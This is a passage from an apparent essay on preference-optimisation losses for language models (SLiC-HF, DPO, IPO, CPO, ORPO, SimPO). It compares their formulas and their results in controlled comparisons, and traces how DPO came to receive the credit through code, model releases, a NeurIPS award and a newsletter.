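| Average over length | $\log(1+e^{\,\gamma-\beta(p_w-p_l)})$ |

The last line is SimPO's loss. The corner also gets sharper as the scale $\beta$ grows, because $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta(\delta-m)})$ approaches the hinge. The final step in the conversion is to drop SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term.

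CPO is the third line with $\gamma$ at zero, plus a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer. SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term could use a human-written text or the best-ranked of the model's own candidates, and Google's team found little difference between them. SimPO without length averaging is also the third line, but it has no supervised term as a safeguard. Its poor results therefore apply to a smoothed SLiC loss without that safeguard, not to SLiC-HF itself.

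| Component | SLiC-HF | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Total log-probability | Total log-probability | Log-odds of the mean token probability | Average log-probability |
| Shape of the penalty | Hinge | Logistic | Logistic | Logistic |
| Required lead | $\delta$ | None | None | $\gamma$ |
| Supervised term | Human-written text or best candidate | Preferred answer | Preferred answer | None |
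| Usual starting point | SFT model | Fine-tuned translation model | Pretrained model | SFT or chat model |

Averaging changes the training signal much more than smoothing does. SLiC-HF and CPO push the total log-probabilities of the two answers apart with equal force. SimPO divides each push by the answer's length, so the shorter answer's total gets the stronger push. Totals and averages can also rank the two answers differently, as they do for the pair with 60 and 40 tokens.

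The size of the required lead also changes. SLiC-HF used a $\delta$ of 1 for the whole answer. The settings that Meng and co-authors chose for their four models require a lead of 0.12 to 0.8 per token, or 24 to 160 in total if both answers are 200 tokens long. At that length, a $\beta$ of 2 on the averages equals a multiplier of 0.01 on the totals, which is the low end of the range they searched for DPO's $\beta$.

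RRHF had already averaged over length, and SimPO's reward is RRHF's score multiplied by $\beta$. SimPO can therefore also be described as RRHF with a smoothed hinge and a target margin, but without the supervised term.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* similarly groups SimPO with CPO. It offers SimPO as an option inside the CPO trainer that adds the margin and length averaging and sets the weight of the supervised term to zero. Users can turn that term back on, which the documentation recommends for more stable training. Xu released a Llama-3 model trained this way, *Llama 3 Instruct 8B CPO SimPO*. In effect, the combination restores a safeguard that SLiC-HF had from the start. In *SPO*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that SimPO and CPO train efficiently but tend to overoptimise and then get worse. Their own remedy was a penalty with its minimum at a finite margin.

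### How the three papers treat SLiC-HF

Xu and colleagues call CPO "an evolution of DPO" and don't mention SLiC-HF or RRHF in the body of their paper. Neither do Hong and colleagues, who also leave out CPO. They motivate ORPO's penalty with the unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues, and compare the compute ORPO needs with what RLHF and DPO need. They say that ORPO, unlike earlier work, needs neither a fine-tuning stage nor a reference model. SLiC-HF doesn't contradict this, because it starts from a fine-tuned model. But a reader who knew only the ORPO paper would probably think that preference training without a reference model was new in 2024.

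The first version of SimPO cites SLiC-HF once, for generating training pairs from the SFT model, and cites RRHF among methods that rank several answers. It credits ORPO and a pairwise version of Meta's CRINGE loss as simpler objectives without a reference model, but omits SLiC-HF, which belonged in that list. An appendix does acknowledge that SimPO without length averaging resembles CPO. The team did not test SimPO against its three closest relatives, SLiC-HF, RRHF and CPO.

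A later version fixes most of this. It adds all three as baselines, prints their losses beside SimPO's, and describes RRHF's length-normalised log-likelihood as similar to SimPO's reward. It gives SLiC-HF's calibration term in its original form from May 2023, without the reference model that other authors had added. However, when Meng and co-authors explain the target margin, they compare it with IPO's target and with margins in older classifiers, but not with SLiC-HF's $\delta$.

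None of the authors appears to have publicly disputed the credit. Xu's joint CPO-SimPO model suggests that Xu, at least, was content to treat the methods as complementary.

### Reformulations and real changes

CPO is derived from DPO, but the result is close to the previously published SLiC-HF. Like SLiC-HF's, its comparison term favors the preferred output over the rejected one, but it uses a smooth loss instead of a hinge and requires no margin. With the supervised term included, CPO is nearly a reformulation of SLiC-HF. Xu and colleagues contributed more through their translation work, which showed that a model can learn from pairs in which even the rejected translation is good.

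Hong and colleagues argue for ORPO by citing its single training stage and its odds ratio. The single stage is a real change from SLiC-HF, although the ORPO paper credits a 2023 ranking method by Feifan Song and others with merging supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The odds ratio is new among the methods compared here, but its benefit is less certain because a different scale can reproduce part of it. When Meng and co-authors tested ORPO, they started it from the same SFT models as the other methods. This made the comparison of losses fair, but it removed the single training stage, which is ORPO's main difference from SLiC-HF and RRHF.

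The SimPO paper attributes the method's success to one key design, the use of average log-probability as a reward that matches generation, and treats the target margin as an addition. RRHF already used the average, and SLiC-HF already used a margin and no reference model. SimPO is more than a reformulation of SLiC-HF, because averaging changes the direction of the update whenever the two answers differ in length. It is much closer to RRHF, from which it differs in the margin, the smooth penalty and the missing supervised term. Dropping that term didn't reduce the number of settings to tune, since *SimPER* (2025) counts two each for SLiC, CPO and SimPO.

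Meng and co-authors openly started from DPO, so SimPO is an extension of it, though its loss belongs with the ranking losses of 2023. They added a combination nobody had tried, and ablations showing that length averaging makes up for much of what is lost by dropping the reference model.

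## Whether the losses differ in controlled comparisons

Meng and co-authors reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 7.5 points on one benchmark, and most papers on a new loss contain a similar claim. These results are hard to compare because each group chose its own models and data and had an interest in tuning its own method well. If an advantage disappears when researchers hold everything else fixed, the inventors don't deserve credit for an improvement, though they may still deserve it for an idea.

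Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the company T-Tech made the most thorough attempt at a controlled comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). They compared DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four later variants (ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero). They did not test SLiC-HF or KTO, although APO-Zero is almost the same as KTO.

### Giving every loss the same starting point

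The team trained a model with each loss, starting from the same supervised model and using the same preference pairs. They tuned each loss separately, usually trying four learning rates and at least six values of the scaling parameter $\beta$. The best $\beta$ for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1 for SimPO, so a single default value would have put most of the methods at a disadvantage. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

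ORPO and ASFT did not fit this scheme at first, because they combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore moved the supervised term into a separate stage. The table shows how this changed length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on UltraFeedback.

| Training procedure | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
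| One stage, from the pretrained model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Supervised stage, then the full loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Supervised stage, then the comparison term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% in the same test. ORPO matched that score only without the single-stage training that set it apart from SLiC-HF. Single-stage training appears to have lowered ORPO's score by about nine points here.

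The team then multiplied the log-odds in both losses by $\beta$, which the original versions implicitly fix at 1. Tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's win rate on Reddit summaries by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO gained 3.5 points and ASFT 8.3.

The work also contains some useful algebra about ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), which Wang and others published in 2024. With $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the length-averaged probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, ASFT's comparison term simplifies to

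$$-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)$$

ASFT's term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer plus the unlikelihood penalty of Welleck and colleagues, applied to the whole rejected answer instead of single tokens. ORPO's comparison term is ASFT's term plus $\log\big(P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big)$, which is never positive. For the pair in the ORPO example, with probabilities of 0.497 and 0.387, ASFT's term is 1.188 and ORPO's is 0.494.

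### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

After these changes, the clearest remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss uses separate terms to push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down. The table gives each method's best results in three of the tests. The maths column averages six benchmarks with checkable answers.

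| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
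| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

On summaries, almost every method won more than 90% of its comparisons, which left little room for differences. On the harder tests with larger models, all four pairwise losses scored higher than all four pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this one produced the largest gap on every measure for the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held for Mistral 7B. Results were mixed for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, and the two groups performed about equally on maths with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

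The best-controlled comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, which use the same odds-based score and differ only in how the loss combines the scores. Their results differ by 7.4 points on Arena-Hard and 2.0 points in maths. DPO and ORPO are both pairwise but compute their scores differently, and their maths averages differ by at most 0.01 points.

A poor choice of score can do more damage than a pointwise loss, although Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of comparison matters most and the score is secondary. They also tested a score derived from a different version of the KL penalty, and its pairwise version averaged 28.4% in maths on the 14-billion-parameter model, below every pointwise loss in the table. They class Cal-DPO as pointwise, which is debatable because its formula includes a pairwise term. However, at the $\beta$ they selected for the 8-billion-parameter model, its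 pointwise terms push scores towards about ±1,667 and probably dominate.

The pairwise losses were not fully interchangeable either. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, a gap larger than the margins of error, but IPO did best on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. DPO and IPO also did better than the other methods when the supervised stage used only 1–5% of the available conversations, possibly because their reference model steadies training. With 10% of the conversations, every method reached at least 95% of the score it achieved with all of them.

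Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. A model may give high scores to all answers to one prompt and low scores to all answers to another. Pairwise losses are unaffected by such shifts because they cancel in the difference between scores, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO's derivation. Pointwise losses penalize them even when the model already ranks the answers correctly. The team tested this on very small networks, adding the same bonus to both answers for half of the prompts. In that simplified setting, DPO, SimPO and ORPO became a single loss because they differ mainly in how they compute an answer's score.

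The results also have some bearing on KTO. APO-Zero's loss is $-\sigma(\beta s_w)+\sigma(\beta s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two answers' log-ratios. Adding 1 gives KTO's loss on the same two answers, with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. Douwe Kiela co-wrote both the APO and KTO papers. Ethayarajh and co-authors had found that fixing the reference point made KTO worse, so APO-Zero's scores may understate what KTO would have achieved. The comparison also doesn't test learning from unpaired data, which is what KTO was designed for.

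SLiC-HF's absence matters more for the question of priority. The best evidence on the hinge loss still comes from Google's RSO experiments and the tests by Tang and colleagues.

*RainbowPO* (2024), by Zhao, Winata and colleagues (a different Zhao from the lead author of SLiC), combines the changes introduced by separate DPO variants and tests what each contributes. Gorbatovski and colleagues place it among studies that vary the margin or the score but keep the pairwise comparison, so it could not detect the difference that mattered most in the Gorbatovski group's tests. A change that contributes little to the combination may also still have been useful in the method that introduced it. Length averaging, for example, may add less to a method whose reference model already partly corrects for length.

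### How software can make a method look weak

Hugging Face ran an early comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO using its own library, TRL. According to the project's description, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the team trained two chat models, each on a different dataset, with all three losses and ten values of $\beta$ (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), for a total of 60 runs. All the runs were meant to use a fixed learning rate.

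People often say that a coding error initially made IPO look weak in this comparison. The project description can't confirm this because it contains no scores. In its blog series *RLHF and alternatives*, Argilla told readers to use the development version of TRL for IPO because of a discrepancy, but did not explain what the discrepancy was or whether it had affected results. The most likely candidate is the averaging over an answer's tokens, which Hugging Face later described in its documentation of the IPO loss and which is absent from the IPO paper's formula.

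If the early code summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, it followed the IPO paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues also list IPO as a method without averaging, and their version did well. But their best $\beta$ on UltraFeedback was 0.001 for all three models, which makes IPO's target margin, $1/(2\beta)$, 500 for the whole answer.

| $\beta$ | Target if the code adds up log-probabilities | Equivalent total if it averages over 200 tokens |
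|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 111 |

Without averaging, every value in Hugging Face's search would have kept the policy much closer to the reference model than the best setting in the later study. With averaging, the same values cover the useful range. This would explain why IPO did poorly at first and recovered later, without any fault in its underlying idea. But the models and data differed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

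Most people who try a new method use a library's version of it, so a mismatch like this can affect many comparisons. DeepMind's researchers could have gained a reputation for a weak method because of code they had not written. If averaging made IPO competitive in practice, some of the credit belongs to whoever added it. A version of the documentation from August 2026 no longer mentions averaging in its description of IPO, which makes the difference harder to notice.

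DPO also had a slow start. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a delay after DPO's release while people worked out suitable data and settings, especially the surprisingly low learning rates it needed. An early comparison with unsuitable data or settings could have damaged DPO's reputation too.

### When DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent

Benchmarks can miss differences that appear only under particular conditions. In recent theoretical work, researchers look for those conditions, mostly by dropping the assumption that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on that assumption.

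Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward, and that the data are unlimited. A real network can express only some of the possible implied rewards. DPO finds the true reward if it is among them. Otherwise, it finds the expressible reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collected.

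Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number $t$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. It starts at $t=0$, where each answer has probability one third and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. The true rewards of A and C differ by 1, and DPO can match that difference only by setting $\beta t=1$.

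With $\beta$ at 10, $t$ is 0.1. A's probability rises to 36.7%, and the probability of B, the best answer, falls to 30.1%. The average reward drops to about 1.97, so training has made the policy worse. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead make $t$ slightly negative, raising B's probability to about 35% and the average reward to about 2.02. DPO would also favour B if all three pairs were equally common.

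The example shows that DPO can fail even with perfect labels and unlimited data, but not how often this happens with large language models, which have billions of parameters instead of one. The general analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, so that the policy stays close to the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, with extra variables that make up for the rewards the policy can't represent. They report that it predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO.

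RLHF does better in this example because its reward model can represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when it can't. They measure a policy by the true reward it earns minus the KL penalty, and again assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
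|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either can do better |

In the bottom-right case, however, the two methods reach the same result if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can imply. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, can then outperform both. But it can't always close the gap in the bottom-left case, even with the sampling method proposed in *PILAF*.

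It is hard to tell which case applies in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI once trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which could favour DPO. But judging an answer may be easier than writing one, so a small reward model may be good enough.

Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has an advantage when data is limited, even if both models are flexible enough. In their example, the reward depends on only $k$ of an answer's $d$ features. DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while a reward model's error can shrink to roughly $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, that is 0.1 for DPO and about 0.0009 for the reward model, ignoring constant factors. The reward model gets this advantage from an estimator designed to select a small set of relevant features. Ordinary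 reward models don't explicitly impose such a limit, so the gap could be much smaller in practice.

Both analyses assume the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to DPO when people's preferences don't follow it. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, and B to C equally often, each log-odds is 1, so the log-odds of A over C must be 2, or 88.1%. If people actually prefer A to C only 73.1% of the time, their preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

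Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding the log-odds around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A. Here the sum is $1+1-1=1$, and under Bradley-Terry it would be 0. They square this sum, average it over prompts and random triples of answers, and call the result triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. They prove that DPO's lowest achievable loss exceeds the ideal by at most the sum of two terms. The first reflects the network's limited capacity, and a larger network can make it as small as desired. The second depends on triangle-curl and does not change with network size. If the scores and log-odds are bounded, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to triangle-curl.

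Wills and colleagues also link the loss to DPO's accuracy, meaning how often it raises the probability of the answer people prefer relative to the other one. If the loss is within 0.005 of the ideal, accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. The results require the two answers in a pair to be independent draws from the same source, and they exclude pairs on which people are unanimous. Wills and colleagues stress that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good writing, since both answers can become less probable.

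DPO shares this limit with RLHF, whose reward model also gives each answer a single score. The limit applies in some form to any method that predicts preferences from a difference between scores, although the effect on training depends on the loss.

### What similar scores imply about originality

Getting the same score is weak evidence that two methods are the same invention. DPO and ORPO scored almost the same in maths, yet DPO corrects for a reference model while ORPO compares odds, and their gradients differ on most pairs. Very different procedures can produce equally good models when the data and the starting model largely determine the result.

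A large difference in scores isn't good evidence of originality either. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned one multiplier in ASFT, its score on Reddit summaries rose by 43 points, far more than the gap between any two of the tuned losses on that task. Tuning a multiplier doesn't create a new method. Comparing the formulas, as they did for ORPO and ASFT, is a better test.

Similar scores weaken claims based on performance. In the controlled study, SimPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, a difference within the margins of error. Meng and co-authors can still take credit for showing that a method without a reference model can perform about as well as DPO.

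A derivation can earn credit even if it doesn't improve benchmark scores. Gopalan and colleagues could not have asked whether DPO recovers the true reward if Rafailov and colleagues had not identified the reward that a policy implies. Azar and colleagues' explanation of DPO's growing margins holds whether or not IPO scores higher on a benchmark.

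## How the credit came to rest with DPO

DPO is better known than the other methods, although their scores are similar. The whole family is named after it, as is a training stage in many published models, while SLiC-HF gets only a passing mention even in some accounts that get the dates right. DPO gained most of this lead between May 2023 and January 2024, through public code, two successful models, a conference prize and an influential newsletter. These steps are easy to date, but it is harder to say which of them mattered.

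### The size of the gap

Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of openly released language models, counts how many of them cite each paper. In March 2026 its entry for the DPO paper showed "1,000+" models. One copy of the entry for the SLiC-HF paper showed none, while the count in December 2025 was eight. Even using the higher figure for SLiC-HF, DPO leads by more than a hundred to one.

The count measures which paper people name when they publish a model, and it probably overstates the difference in how often they used each method. Someone who trains with a hinge loss in a program called the DPO trainer is likely to call the result a DPO model and cite the Stanford paper.

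Rankings of influential papers also put DPO near the top. The March 2026 edition of Paper Digest, which ranks papers by conference, placed DPO (Rafailov et al.) second for NeurIPS 2023, IPO (Azar et al.) first for AISTATS 2024, and SimPO (Meng et al.) fifth for NeurIPS 2024. AISTATS is much smaller than NeurIPS, so IPO's first place doesn't mean it has more citations than DPO. SLiC-HF has no conference version, so it can't appear in these rankings.

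Parisot and Zavrel (2024) rank the most cited AI papers of 2023 in *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs* and call citations a clear signal of the innovations that shape the field. That is a reasonable view of influence, but the second group to publish can gain influence as easily as the first.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) distinguishes DPO, which starts from the RLHF objective, from a group of methods that sample several answers, rate them with a reward model, and then fine-tune on the best answer or apply a ranking loss. The survey's examples of this group include RRHF but not SLiC-HF, which predates DPO. The distinction is a sound account of the methods' origins, but SLiC-HF-direct fits neither side because it applies a ranking loss without a reward model.

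Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, mentions SLiC-HF in one sentence, as the earlier release, and spends nearly all the rest on DPO. Lambert's 2026 lecture based on that chapter leaves SLiC-HF out of both the slides and the reference list. The lecture includes IPO in a "zoo" of variants that each change the loss to fix a limitation, which is fair because IPO's inventors started from DPO. These accounts more often omit SLiC-HF than misclassify it as a DPO variant.

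There are neutral names for the family. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja, 2026) has one in its title, as does a 2025 paper by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Lambert's label seems to have caught on a little more than he thinks, at least among people who compare the methods.

### Five months without a successful recipe

DPO didn't become popular immediately. Rafailov and colleagues presented it at an ICML workshop in the summer of 2023 and released their code publicly. Its core is only a few lines long, and Lambert reprints it in the textbook.

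But a short program doesn't supply the data or the settings, and by Lambert's account people didn't find ones that worked until about the fall. Reinforcement learning wasn't entirely out of reach for open projects. In *Life after DPO*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Lambert (2024) lists StableVicuna and calls it ahead of its time. Its developers had trained it with PPO before either SLiC-HF or DPO came out.

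DPO's fortunes improved with Zephyr-β, a model Hugging Face released in October 2023. Its developers started from Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a new public dataset of answers rated by an AI model. They used a learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, of about $5\times10^{-7}$. Lambert describes this rate as weirdly low, though it later became standard. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks a chatbot's answers out of ten, Zephyr scored 7.34. WizardLM, a 13-billion-parameter model from that April, had scored 6.35 without DPO. The two models had different starting points and data, so the gap can't be attributed to DPO alone.

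The choice of data probably mattered a great deal. Lambert showed preliminary results for Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert then worked. Training it with DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons produced small gains in chat, safety and truthfulness, while training it on UltraFeedback produced larger ones. The original DPO paper had used Anthropic's data for its dialogue experiment, so anyone who copied that experiment in the summer of 2023 would have been using the weaker dataset.

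Tülu 2 followed in November 2023 and extended DPO to 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of Zephyr. Its largest version scored 7.89 on MT-Bench. Lambert credits it with confirming the Zephyr result and starting the argument over DPO and PPO in earnest. DPO didn't win by having the best score. In the same slides, Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, has a score of 8.09, above every model except GPT-4 at the time.

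Somebody could have trained a model like Zephyr with SLiC-HF instead of DPO in October 2023, and might well have got a good chatbot. SLiC-HF's hinge loss accepts the same preference pairs, can be used to train the same Mistral model, and needs one network where DPO needs two. But once the DPO version existed, other groups could copy a recipe with known settings, whereas a group that preferred the hinge loss would have had to search for its own.

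### A prize and a letter

In a press release of 11 December 2023, NeurIPS (2023) announced two Outstanding Main Track Papers and two Outstanding Main Track Runner-Ups. DPO was one of the runners-up (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). The conference's own awards page calls the category "Outstanding Paper Runner-up".

Later accounts soon dropped the distinction between runner-up and winner. *New ideas in AI* (Basta, Abram and Kaufmann, 2024), an article on an investment firm's website, credited Archit Sharma and Rafael Rafailov with the "2023 NeurIPS Outstanding Paper". The runner-up award was still a considerable honour, since the conference had accepted 3,540 papers from more than 13,000 submissions.

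Chelsea Finn, who supervised the DPO work, sat on the six-person committee for the main-track awards. Globerson and colleagues say that the process took conflicts of interest into account, but they don't explain how. There is no sign that Finn's membership affected the outcome. SLiC-HF couldn't have competed in any case, because it wasn't a NeurIPS paper.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who also teaches at Stanford, endorsed DPO a few weeks later, in January 2024. In *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* (Ng, 2024), one of his regular letters in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, he wrote that the DPO paper had made him want to give its authors a standing ovation, a rare reaction for him. He cautiously predicted that DPO would have a huge impact within a few years.

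Ng's letter explains DPO well for a general reader and correctly credits the Stanford group with working out the reward function that a given language model is best at maximising. His claim that DPO achieves RLHF's objective better than most implementations of RLHF goes further than the evidence, because the experiment behind it compared DPO with only two implementations of PPO, on film reviews. The letter doesn't mention SLiC-HF-direct, which also offered the practical advantage Ng describes, training a language model without a separate reward model.

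Other writers repeated the endorsement. Later that month, de Gregorio's *DPO, Open-Source's New Weapon in the AI War* (2024) opened with Ng's remark about the standing ovation and presented DPO as a way for open-source developers to challenge the big technology companies. DeepLearning.AI's *Human Feedback Without Reinforcement Learning* introduced DPO as "new work" that avoids the cumbersome step of reinforcement learning. That introduction is accurate about DPO, but it would leave readers thinking that Stanford had been the first to drop reinforcement learning, a claim that does not appear in the DPO paper.

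The prize and the letter came too late to explain DPO's early adoption. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were released before either, and Ng cites Mistral's Mixtral as a strong model that had already adopted DPO. Specialists were already using the method when the prize and the letter brought it to a much wider public, so the two may have done more to spread its name than to increase its use.

Ng also complained that the media focus too much on large companies, and suspected that DPO would have made "a huge PR splash" had one of them published it. The closest thing to a test of that is SLiC-HF, which Google published twelve days before DPO. It had many of the same practical attractions but got very little attention. A famous employer was clearly not enough, though the test is imperfect because SLiC-HF had no theory comparable to DPO's and Google doesn't seem to have promoted it.

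### How the software fixed the name

Programmers did as much as anyone to establish DPO as the name for the group. Hugging Face's TRL library has a program called the DPO trainer, which loads preference pairs, runs the policy and the reference model on them, and computes the reference-corrected margin. Only the last step, which turns that margin into a logistic, hinge or squared loss, depends on the method, so one program can support all three. As a side effect, users now select Google's hinge loss and DeepMind's squared loss as settings of a trainer named after Stanford's method.

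This arrangement also helps explain how the amended SLiC formula spread. The program subtracts the reference model's margin before it applies the chosen loss, so using a hinge there gives the amended loss from Google's RSO paper rather than the SLiC-HF loss of May 2023.

Hugging Face's trainers group the methods more by the input they need than by who invented them. KTO takes single ratings instead of pairs, so it can't share DPO's program and has its own, documented in *KTO Trainer*. SimPO takes pairs but needs no reference model, and it is a setting inside the trainer for CPO. The original SLiC-HF would belong with CPO by the same logic, but the DPO trainer uses the later formula.

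torchtune, a fine-tuning library from the PyTorch project, gives the hinge loss yet another name. The documentation page PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss* labels it the "Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) or 'hinge' loss". SLiC comes up only in a passage adapted from the RSO paper, and the page names Hugging Face's DPO trainer as the basis for its code. The setting $\gamma$ appears as the equivalent of DPO's temperature, meaning $\beta$.

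This label is defensible because the RSO paper introduced the hinge loss with the reference model inside, but it is misleading about the method. RSO is distinctive in how it selects answers for training, which a loss function can't reproduce. Someone who applies torchtune's "RSO" loss to an ordinary preference dataset is running a hinge-loss version of DPO, not RSO.

DPO kept the same name throughout, so its users could cite the paper named in the program's title. Users who wanted to credit the hinge loss properly would have had to read several papers.

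### Use in models up to 2026

After the first successes, larger developers adopted DPO. The table lists models that Lambert says, in his chapter and lecture, used DPO or a variant of it. The dates for the older models are those of their technical reports.

| Model | Developer | Date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β | Hugging Face | October 2023 | On AI-rated answers, from Mistral 7B |
| Tülu 2 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2023 | Up to 70 billion parameters |
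| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | DPO or a variant |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | July 2024 | DPO or a variant |
| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2024 | With a larger set of AI-labelled preferences |
| SmolLM 3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
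| LFM2 | Liquid AI | November 2025 | Length-normalised, before a last stage of reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | December 2025 | Combined with binary classifier optimisation (BCO) |

Lambert recalls that working on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025. By 2026 he was asking why DPO so seldom comes up at the frontier. He thinks it produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. In the textbook, he cites several comparisons in which DPO came out "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He expects the rise of reasoning models, whose developers rely mainly on reinforcement learning, to make that gap permanent.

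The later entries also show how much more the name DPO now covers. LFM2's version divides by the length of the answer, as BRIO and RRHF did before DPO existed. Nemotron 3 adds a loss from Kakao Brain. Olmo 3 draws on delta learning, the finding that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. For example, developers can pair an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and treat the larger model's answer as the preferred one. Nobody has to judge the individual pair, whereas Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss for comparisons made by humans.

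Some of the credit given to DPO for these models therefore belongs to people who improved the data or changed the loss. Readers seldom see this, because developers tend to write only "DPO" in a model's description and leave the details to a technical report.

### Luck, effectiveness and other explanations

People took up DPO rather than SLiC-HF. Lambert writes that SLiC-HF "did not catch on due to a combination of luck and effectiveness". He worked on open models throughout this period, so he was well placed to observe this, but he doesn't elaborate, and the phrase could mean several things.

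If "effectiveness" means that DPO trains better models, Google's RSO experiments offer some support, though they used an unusual setting for the uncorrected hinge loss and their measures disagreed on Reddit summaries. It is also doubtful that many people tried SLiC-HF and got poor results. Failed attempts leave few traces, but there are few traces of successful ones either, which suggests that too few people ran the method for it to have been rejected on its merits.

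This reading is harder to hold because Lambert argues, in both the chapter and the lecture, that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If so, DPO's loss can't have been so much more effective than a hinge loss that the difference settled who got the credit. "Effectiveness" makes more sense if it means whether other people could pick up the method and train a good chatbot with it.

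SLiC-HF was weaker by that standard. It tested its method only on summaries of Reddit posts, at a time when many people wanted to reproduce ChatGPT. DPO's dialogue experiment was small, but it showed that the method worked on the kind of task those people cared about.

Google's team had also put much of its effort into the sample-rank version, which needs a trained ranking model, and the simpler direct version got less attention. This emphasis shaped how the team itself later described the method. In the abstract of the RSO paper, Liu and colleagues describe SLiC as learning from pairs sampled from the SFT model, and DPO as learning directly from preference data without a separate reward model. SLiC-HF-direct had learned directly from preference data in this way before DPO, but the abstract attributes the feature only to Stanford's method, even though all six of SLiC-HF-direct's inventors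 co-wrote the paper.

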